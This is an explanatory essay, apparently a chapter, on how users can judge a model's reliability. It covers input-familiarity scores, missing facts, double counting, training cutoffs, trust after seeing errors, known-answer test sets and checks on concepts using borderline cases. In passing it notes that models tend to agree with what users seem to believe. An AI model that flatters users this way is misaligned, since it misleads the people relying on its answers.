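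Park and colleagues tried a more detailed display, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an input resembled the training data. Most of the familiar inputs scored 90 or more. They showed 192 online participants, who were not clinicians, 24 invented results from the skin, lung and Parkinson's disease models. Half of the results included the score. They told participants each model was 90 per cent accurate. Participants rated how far they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

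High scores raised trust (an effect of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the maximum) more than low scores reduced it (0.32). Effects on willingness to make a medical decision were smaller, at 0.20 and 0.16. Participants also learned something about which inputs the models could handle. When they were later asked to pick the high-scoring inputs from a set of five, their choices overlapped with the correct set by 0.75 for images and 0.64 for movement data, where 1 is a perfect match. The study shows that people respond to the score, but the scenarios were hypothetical and it doesn't show that people make better medical decisions.

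The score is only as reliable as the software that detects unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues set their detectors to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. At that setting, one detector flagged all the photographs of faces but only 10 per cent of the second collection of skin images, on which the model's accuracy had dropped by 18 points. Another flagged 95 per cent of the faces and 26 per cent of the skin images. The detectors thus worked best on photographs of faces, which most users could recognise as unsuitable themselves. An unfamiliar input that looked more like the familiar ones, such as a proper photograph of a lesion from a different clinic, would usually have received a high score, and high scores affected trust more than low scores did.

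Park and colleagues called the display a "confidence score", which could also mislead people because it measured how familiar the input was, not how likely the answer was to be right. A patient who sees a score of 98 might reasonably think the diagnosis has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, but a model that is 90 per cent accurate on familiar cases gets one in ten of them wrong. "Similar to the training images" would be a safer label.

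All these experiments used models built for a single prediction task. Software can produce a warning relatively easily when each case is a row of numbers that it can compare with the training data. A request to a language model has no fixed form, and usually only the developer can examine the training text. The experiments are good evidence that people can use a correct warning, but they don't establish that a chat assistant could give one.

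### Facts the model cannot see

Even on an ordinary case, the model may lack a fact that the user has. Researchers call such a fact an unobservable if it is relevant to the outcome. The user can check for unobservables by listing the facts that would change the answer, then looking for each one in the request, the attached files and any database the model can access. For example, the caseworker would list the landlord's letter and then not find it in the application forms.

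If office rules allow it, she can add the letter and ask again. She should also try a version in which the landlord has renewed the lease, and run each version more than once because answers vary. If the ranking moves in the expected direction, that suggests the letter was missing and the assistant can use it. If the ranking stays the same, the letter may still be relevant. The assistant may be ranking on income, in which case it and she still differ in the concept they are using.

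Many prediction models accept only a fixed set of inputs, so users with other relevant information have to adjust the model's answer themselves. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people often do this by habit. Participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and tended to give its forecast the same weight every time. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and the user expects 140. A user who always averages the two forecasts will answer 120, whether the 140 comes from knowing about a planned promotion or from a guess. They will rely on the algorithm too much when they have relevant information it lacks, and too little when they don't. This habit increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

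Showing people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced the error by 25 per cent. Another intervention encouraged people to stop averaging the two forecasts and to adjust the algorithm's only for their private information. It reduced the error by 34 per cent. In the sales example, the user would start at 100 and add only the sales that the promotion was likely to bring in.

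*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity*, the study mentioned earlier in connection with child welfare, tested a similar idea with less success. In its experiment, 664 people predicted house prices with help from a model. They saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them, which were the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Its accuracy was about 70 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for a version that had all eight. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses, then predicted 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts raised the predicted price half the time and lowered it the other half, so people could not succeed by always going above the model.

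One group received no prompt about the missing facts, another received a prompt at the start, and a third received that prompt plus a reminder with every house. On average, all three groups' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with one prompt and $20,200 with reminders. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

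The prompts did change how people reached their answers. Participants with a lot of experience browsing homes for sale relied less on the model than others. One wrote that its predictions were no help, "especially since they were missing information". With constant reminders, experienced participants instead combined the model's prediction with the facts it lacked. Their errors also appeared to fall, but the three groups included only 172 experienced participants, too few to be sure. Less experienced participants used the quality rating more when they had constant reminders, but were not reliably more accurate. A single prompt at the start made their predictions slightly worse than no prompt.

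The researchers offer several explanations. Participants had only eight facts to read and got feedback on 12 houses, so they could work out for themselves which of the missing facts mattered, and 80 per cent mentioned using at least one. The prompts therefore added little. They might help more in child welfare, where a worker may have hundreds of facts to consider and seldom learns the outcome soon. The harm to less experienced participants may have come from a general loss of trust in the model, since a single notice that it lacks information doesn't show how much to adjust its answer. Constant reminders named the missing facts at the moment of decision, which may have limited people's doubts to those facts.

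### Counting the same fact twice

Prompts about missing facts can also lead users to count the same advantage twice. The type of heating, for example, was a good guide to the price of a house on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the quality rating. Related facts already in the model provided most of the same information. If newer houses tend to have better heating, an estimate that uses the year of construction already includes much of the value of good heating before the user adds more for it.

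The same error can occur when the user and the model get the same fact from different sources. Suppose 10 per cent of housing applicants face eviction within six months, and rent arrears multiply the odds by four. The assistant uses the arrears listed on an applicant's form and correctly estimates the risk at 31 per cent. The caseworker hears about the same arrears on a home visit. If she treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she wrongly raises the estimate to 64 per cent, because the 31 per cent already accounts for the arrears.

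Participants in the house-price experiment did not make this mistake, but the experiment was a weak test because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, so people had little reason to pay attention to it. Professionals do seem to make the mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues on radiologists who used AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two.

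In Amin and colleagues' model, the harm from double counting depends on how much information the person and the AI share. If overlap is low, even people who ignore it benefit from the AI. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one adds enough new information to make up for the double counting. If overlap is high, it is best for the person to decide alone when the AI is weak and for the AI to decide alone when it is strong, and giving the person AI advice is never the best option. These results depend on the assumption that people never learn to allow for the overlap.

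The user should therefore ask not only whether the model has a particular fact, but also whether it has something that would reveal the same information. The caseworker can look for arrears on the form before she raises her estimate. If she is using a language model, she can also ask what it has assumed about the applicant's rent, though its reply may not describe what affected the ranking. But if nobody has recorded a fact as data, such as how frightened an applicant seemed, nobody can test how much of it the model has already picked up from other information.

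### Events after the training cutoff

To check whether a language model's training ended too early for a question, the user can work out when the right answer could last have changed and compare that date with the training cutoff in the developer's documentation. The cutoff can be a problem for a question about the current level of housing benefit, but not for one about how tenancies worked in 1990. Asking the model for its cutoff is less reliable, because most of the text it learned from was written before it existed, and it may give the date of an earlier model.

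A model has usually seen much less about the last months before its cutoff than it would have if training had ended later, because people keep writing about events for years. Some developers therefore also publish an earlier date, up to which they consider the model's knowledge reliable. A recent rule change is especially easy for a model to miss, since the training data may contain only a few pages about the new version and thousands about the old one.

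Web search narrows this gap considerably. A model that finds the current benefit rate on a government website no longer depends on its training for that number. But it may answer from memory if nothing suggests that the rate has changed. The user should check that the model did search, and check the date of the page it used, because a page found today may describe last year's rule. Search is also limited to material that someone has published and the search tool can open, so it would not find the landlord's letter.

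Users can close that gap by supplying documents, provided they know which ones matter. If the caseworker attaches her visit notes, the model can have the information about the letter that it lacked. But it may not read the whole file, since some systems divide long files into passages and give the model only those that seem relevant. She can check by asking the model to quote the sentence about the eviction and comparing the quotation with her notes.

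With either method, the model can still misinterpret an unfamiliar case. For example, a model given a town's unusual allocation rules may interpret them as if they were the common kind. Both methods also leave the user and the model with more in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### What published documentation can tell a user

Developers publish documents that can help with these checks. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. A data statement describes a collection of text, including whose language it contains. For a model with a narrow task, such documents can settle a question about one case. If Liu and colleagues' pretrial release model had a card stating that every defendant in its training data was at least 25, a user would know that a 22-year-old defendant fell outside that data. A list of the house-price model's inputs would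 show that the number of full bathrooms was not among them.

Documentation for large language models is much less specific. Developers commonly give a cutoff date and the results of many tests, but describe the training text only in broad categories such as public web pages, licensed material and text generated by other models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can show that a developer used a particular kind of source, but it seldom shows whether the training data included one town's allocation rules.

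A model's documentation is better for establishing that information is missing than that it is present. Events after the training cutoff cannot be in the training data, but earlier events may be missing too. Even if the training text included the right page, the model may not reproduce it accurately, because training adjusts the model's internal settings rather than storing a copy of every page. Documentation also cannot list the information available to the model in a particular conversation, which depends on what the user and any connected tools supply.

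Test results have a similar limitation, since they are averages over many questions. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes describing how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases, which is closer to what a user needs. In the skin example, a description might give the model's accuracy on photographs from ordinary phones. Such a description helps only if the developer has tested the relevant subgroup and the user can recognise that a case belongs to it.

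A model that works well in one setting may not work well in another. Lai and colleagues tried a model for detecting toxic comments on a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments. The community may have used language that was rare in the training data, or had a different idea of what counted as toxic. More training examples from the community would help with unfamiliar language, but if people elsewhere had labelled them, the model would still apply the wrong standard.

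## Learning from the model's track record

Published test results seldom cover a user's own kind of case, so most people judge a model by the answers they have already seen from it. But a language model may do the hard parts of a job well and still fail at the easy ones. If the caseworker has watched the assistant summarise a difficult court judgment correctly, she may assume that it can also count the nights a family has spent in a hostel. She would be right to assume this of a colleague, because people who can do the hard parts of a job can nearly always do the easy ones.

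### How people generalise from a few answers

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They describe it with a model like those used to score tests. Each person has one level of ability, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. People project when they apply this reasoning to an AI and judge difficulty by what humans find hard.

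They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether humans found them easy or hard. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that humans found harder. When the share of humans who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, their forecast of ChatGPT's chance of success was about three points lower. They also lost more confidence in it after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

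In a further experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would succeed 72 per cent of the time on average. Yet by the end, 34 per cent of participants were choosing the AI for both. They had apparently concluded that an AI that was better than humans at hard problems must be better at easy ones too.

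Those participants used an AI with a name and a typewriter effect, like a commercial chatbot. This human-like presentation made it harder to learn what the AI was good at. When the researchers presented the same system as a "black box", only 15 per cent chose it for everything, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55 to 73 per cent.

Projection can also put people off a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually gave very useful answers. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were less understandable than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the less understandable mistakes, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

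*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people also overestimate how closely an AI's choices resemble human choices.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences across many subjects. Their "human generalization function" is written b(x | x′, f). It is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′. Subtracting the person's earlier belief gives the effect of that one observation:

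Change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 kinds of task in two standard collections of AI tests. Most random pairs of questions produced no change in people's beliefs. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, did not change how well people expected it to do at arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. This small model predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time on average) than after a right one (32 per cent).

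A more capable model can do worse if its successes lead people to give it questions it can't answer. In one of their examples, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and the user gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees some of its successes may decide it can do all mathematics. If that user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get two-thirds of them right, while the weaker model gets all of its arithmetic questions right.

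To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b the person's belief, each case scores

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The score is higher when people are confident in the model's correct answers and doubt its wrong ones. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are, and a user with a given α relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When that threshold was 50 per cent, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models. At 99 per cent (α = 99) it had the worst, because the score then depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong, and they doubted GPT-4's slightly too little.

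The reversal was small. At the 99 per cent threshold, Alpaca, a much weaker model than GPT-4, had the best score, 0.392, while GPT-4 scored 0.379. At 90 per cent, GPT-4 was still ahead. The comparison also used beliefs predicted by the small language model rather than measured directly. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is mainly historical, but the mechanism could apply to any model whose successes make people overconfident about its weak areas.

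### Uneven competence

Researchers often call a model's abilities "jagged" when it does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why users may meet more of the weak areas than an average suggests. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can answer correctly. Between pylons it has to interpolate, and the longer the span, the less safe the crossing. If spans of two and eight metres alternate, their average length is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

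0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is known as the inspection paradox. In the mathematical version, Gans places the known points at random along a line. For a task at x, between known points at a and b, the uncertainty of the model's answer is

(x − a) × (b − x) ÷ (b − a)

Expected error is zero at either end of a gap and greatest in the middle. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and the gap around it is on average twice as long as the average gap. Expected error across tasks is therefore twice what someone would calculate by giving every gap equal weight.

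Doubling the number of pylons halves both the short and long spans, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones. Similarly, a larger model can make fewer mistakes overall while the remaining mistakes are just as unevenly spread. This assumes that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who deliberately filled the largest gaps in the model's knowledge would make its mistakes more evenly spread.

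A user who knew which tasks a model was reliable on would use it only for those, and might benefit from a model that was too risky to use blindly. Real users have to learn from experience which tasks those are. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks, even for a user who learns efficiently.

It is less clear that people dislike unevenness itself. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

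The researchers predicted that people would use the tool less after seeing more errors, and average bids did fall, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the averages were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. They had predicted that difficulty would have a larger effect when there were several errors, but it did not.

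The last hypothesis was that moving errors to easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as adding two errors on hard ones, within a margin of five cents. This held for three easy errors compared with five hard ones, but not for one easy error compared with three hard ones. Even the successful test is weak evidence, because five cents is nearly the whole difference between bids after one error and bids after five.

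These results seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, but the tasks differed. Anthis and colleagues arranged the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to see. They suggest that people can accept a tool with unfamiliar strengths if the pattern is clear, as they do with calculators. There were also some signs of projection. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did, and people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

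### Learning with and without the right answers

The participants in the diagram experiment could see whether each attempt had failed, but people asking a chatbot for information often cannot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

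The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers counted how often participants adopted the adviser's answer to this last question:

| Experiment and adviser | Last question | Correct answers shown? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
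|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, language model | Participant confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model | Participant usually confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
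| 4, another participant | Participant usually confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Experiments 1 and 2 involved 123 and 128 students, and differed only in whether the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. When they didn't see it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The researchers confirmed this in Experiment 3, where they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The apparent preference for the unhelpful assistant without feedback, 48 per cent against 38, could easily be due to chance.

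In Experiment 3, participants had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the assistant always got it wrong. The 67 per cent for helpful assistants is therefore not a sign of good judgement. Feedback protected people from an assistant with a bad record, but most were still willing to follow one with a good record when it was wrong, because four correct answers could not show them that the fifth would be wrong.

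Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, they followed helpful hints 25 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 6 per cent. Conversation was much more persuasive than these hints, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it made people more responsive to the track record.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83 per cent already adopted the model's answer, compared with 50 per cent who adopted the human's. People began by relying heavily on the model and mostly reduced their reliance when they saw mistakes. A helpful record made a large difference to the model's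 influence on the last question but almost none to the human advisers' influence.

This comparison doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to an expert. The human advisers were not specialists, and in about half their conversations they had to argue against their own original answer. Their explanations may have been unconvincing even when their answers were right. The model's messages were also about four times as long as theirs.

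Participants sometimes followed an assistant they recognised as poor. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61 per cent of the time. In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, they adopted 48 per cent of the assistant's false claims, compared with 81 per cent of its true ones. But those who had rejected false claims were no more sceptical of the assistant at the end. They may have trusted their own answer enough to keep it, but not enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

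Existing knowledge helped only when people were sure of it. Across the four experiments, the models' true claims were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones when participants were 90 per cent confident in their original answer, but only about one point more persuasive when they were 50 per cent confident. Confidence was also a poor guide, since 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

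The study has important limits. The models argued for false answers because the researchers had instructed them to, whereas ordinary errors are unintentional and may be less persuasive. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and each had only five short conversations with the adviser. Months of use might teach people more, or make them less attentive.

### Updating too slowly, and across unrelated tasks

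Even with immediate feedback, people learn about a model's accuracy more slowly than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning trips and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or accept the assistant's answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

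The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far a new observation should change a belief. Suppose that someone starts with a belief of 70 per cent, held as firmly as if it rested on four earlier observations. One failure should reduce it to 56 per cent, because

(4 × 0.70 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.56

Participants moved in the right direction but by only about half the correct amount (0.52 in the main analysis). A typical participant in this example would drop to about 63 per cent. Someone who updates this slowly will eventually recognise an unreliable model, but may accept many wrong answers first.

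Participants' beliefs about the assistant also carried over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. The researchers consider it rational to reset completely between tasks. That may be too strict, since success at one task can be some evidence of general ability when a user knows nothing else about the system. In this experiment, however, the carryover meant that someone who had just seen the assistant do well with pictures would expect too much of its grammar.

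Participants were more likely to accept the assistant's answers when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in themselves.

### Whether feedback improves the final decision

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that feedback improves decisions. They reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so they never learned the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included any conditions with such feedback.

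Berger and colleagues measured synergy with a standardised effect size, Hedges' g, which is positive when the person and AI together beat the better of the two. The 95 per cent credible intervals show how uncertain the estimates are:

| Conditions | Estimated synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
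| AI explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations were associated with better results mainly when people also received feedback. The two rows with explanations differed by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because people learn from an explanation what to look for in the model's answers, and from feedback whether that sign is useful.

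The evidence is tentative because only the interval for explanations without feedback lies entirely on one side of zero, and the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results. The analysis is also correlational. None of the studies compared otherwise identical conditions with and without feedback, so the studies that provided feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to learn. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, but they measured whether people followed the adviser, not whether person and adviser together outperformed either alone. There is therefore good evidence that feedback changes reliance, but how much it improves decisions is less certain.

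### Keeping a small set of questions with known answers

Ordinary use provides little feedback, so users can keep a small set of questions with known answers to test the model. The housing office could use rent arrears that someone has added up by hand, points of tenancy law that its lawyer has confirmed, and past applications to which staff correctly applied the town's allocation rules. Someone should check every answer in the set, because people are often wrong about things they feel sure of. The questions should come from the office's own work and be asked roughly as staff would ask them.

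The set of test questions should include some that seem too easy to ask, and pairs that differ in one detail. People tend to skip these because they would be pointless as a test of a colleague. Each question should go into a new conversation with no hint of the expected answer, since models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe. Repeating some questions will show how much the answers vary by chance.

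Scores are more useful by type of task than as one total. In this invented example, the office asks the same 30 questions before and after the developer updates the model:

| Type of question | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up rent arrears | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| National tenancy law | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The town's allocation rules | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
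| Total | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The total is the same, but staff should now rely on the model less for allocation rules. Checking individual questions helps them judge whether the model really got worse at those rules. If four answers changed from right to wrong and none improved, a result that bad would happen by chance about one time in 16, assuming changes in either direction were equally likely. That is enough reason to stop relying on the model for those rules while someone tests it on more questions of the same type.

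Ten questions are enough to find a serious weakness but not to establish that a model is safe. If the model gets 40 per cent of some type of question wrong, it will almost certainly make at least one error in ten questions. If it gets 5 per cent wrong, the chance of seeing an error is only about 40 per cent. Even ten correct answers out of ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent. For decisions where rare mistakes have serious consequences, the office would need many more questions or a separate check on every answer.

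Written scores also help with the habits that Biswas and colleagues observed. A caseworker who consults the table doesn't have to rely on an impression that changes too slowly, and a separate row for each type makes it less likely that the model's success with arrears will raise her expectations of it on allocation rules. The method cannot settle questions of priority, which have no right answer to score against.

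### Telling users about weak spots in advance

An office that has found a weakness in a model can warn new staff about it, but a general warning is unlikely to be enough. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and to think critically. In the second experiment, 89 per cent still followed an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly did not make people cautious.

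More specific information looks more promising. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of an AI's performance on subgroups of fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve joint accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate. Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a continuous control task. These tasks were narrow, however, and a general-purpose assistant has more weak spots than anyone could list. Anthis and colleagues propose testing whether a description of a generative tool's error pattern would help its users, but have not yet done so.

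Introductory training at the housing office could cover the few tasks that staff do most often. A new caseworker could be asked to predict each result before seeing the assistant summarise a court judgment correctly and then misapply one of the town's rules. This example challenges the assumption that a model that can do the hard task can do the easy one. The training should give the test date and model version for the example, because an update may remove the weakness or shift it to another task.

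## Checking whether the model means the same thing by a concept

A model can score well on a user's test questions and still mean something different by an important word. The difference is easy to miss because the model and the user agree on ordinary cases. Suppose the caseworker and the assistant each mark 100 ordinary files as high need or not, and the files contain every relevant fact. As before, she judges need by the risk of eviction and the assistant judges it by low income. Poorer tenants fall behind on rent more often, so the two measures usually give the same answer, and she and the assistant agree on 92 files. She then picks 20 files for which the measures give opposite answers, such as a poor family with a secure tenancy or a better-paid tenant whose landlord wants the flat back. She and the assistant agree on 5 of these.

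Both results can come from the same assistant. If 10 of the 100 ordinary files were awkward, she and the assistant could agree on the other 90 and on 2 of those 10. A random check of ten files from the 100 would often miss the problem, showing no disagreement about 42 per cent of the time. A random check of three files from the 20 awkward ones would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. The low score also suggests that the assistant is following a different rule, because if it were marking those files at random, it would agree with her on about 10 of the 20.

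The boundaries of people's own concepts also shift with context. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Labov in which people might call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether they were thinking of soup or flowers. The caseworker should therefore ask a colleague to mark the 20 files as well. If the two agree on only 12, the office has no settled concept of need for the assistant to match. The paper also argues that a model's results need to fit human concepts but its way of reaching them need not, which is a reason to compare the answers that people and the model give on the same cases.

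### A test with borderline cases

The caseworker can turn this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Ask the assistant what the word means in this task. A reply such as "low household income" exposes the gap at once. "An urgent housing problem" doesn't, because both sides could accept it.
2. Have it apply the word to borderline cases. To find them, she writes down two things the word could mean and looks for files, or invents some, in which they give different answers. She records her own answers first and starts a new conversation for each file.
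3. Ask what would change each answer, then make that change and ask again. The assistant's account of its reasons may not match what it does.
4. Compare the answers by type of case.

The last step matters because the total hides the pattern. Her 20 files might come out like this:

| Type of file | Number of files | High need, according to the caseworker | High need, according to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
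| Low income, secure home | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Higher income, facing eviction | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The assistant's answers mostly follow income. If it had marked few files of either type as high need, it might have been using her concept with a higher threshold, and she would only have needed to tell it what threshold to use. The files of the three better-paid tenants it marked as high need are worth rereading, since they may show what else affects its answers.

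She can then give the assistant her definition and repeat the test with new borderline files, because it might get the old ones right by copying her answers. If it now applies her definition correctly but still puts families ahead of people who have waited longer, the remaining difference is in priorities.

### Finding which part of the concept differs

Everyday requests often contain words with no definition to check. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI produces bright colours and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and less text. Both are reasonable readings of the request. If the person replies "make it less childish", the AI may change the colours, which were fine, and leave all the text.

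The framework describes each side's interpretation as a "situated conceptual frame", meaning the way it understands a concept for one particular task. Two frames can diverge in seven places:

| Part of the frame | Possible difference over the poster | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (which features matter) | Only one side considers the amount of text | Add it to the list of features |
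| Values | Formal or rounded lettering | Show two versions and choose |
| Relations between features | Whether larger type also needs wider line spacing | State the rule |
| Constraints | Whether the pictures must be scientifically accurate | State the requirement |
| Goals | Whether to aim for readability or novelty | Say which to pursue |
| Importance | How much accessibility counts against looks | Give it more weight |
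| Wider framing | A birthday invitation or a children's museum poster | Offer a better comparison |

Subramonyam and colleagues call the repairs "alignment moves" and sort them by what they change. Some change the information available to the AI, for example by telling it that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. Others change how it interprets, for example by asking it to imagine a child looking at the poster. The rest, including most of those in the table, change part of the frame directly.

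Whether to compare two versions or issue a correction depends on how precisely the user has located the problem. Someone who only feels that a poster is wrong will learn more from comparing versions. A sweeping correction can also spoil parts that were already right. The user and the model can stop once their remaining differences no longer matter for the task, even if their frames are far from identical.

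The framework could help the caseworker ask a more exact question. She can ask the assistant to list what it considers under "need". If the threat of eviction is missing, she can add it. If it is listed but has little weight, she has to change the weight, which may raise the question of whose priorities should apply.

There is little evidence so far that the framework works in practice. Subramonyam and colleagues built it from cognitive science and more than 200 hours of discussion, then used it to reinterpret problems users had reported with three earlier systems. One system wrote quiz questions from textbooks and sometimes missed what was important in a passage. They suggest it may have measured importance by how often a name appeared, whereas a teacher would look for causes and central ideas. They did not test this diagnosis or the repairs, and they acknowledge that a different problem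 may have caused the poor questions.

### Why a correct definition is weak evidence

If a pupil defines a haiku correctly, a teacher will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this assumption holds for language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly had nothing behind their façades.

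Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Human misunderstandings are few and predictable. A pupil who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which classifies every possible example x as valid or not, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which, whenever f is a human interpretation,

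f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

If a model answers every question in S correctly, we can safely infer that it has the right concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model that can misunderstand a concept in other ways may answer them all correctly and still have the wrong concept.

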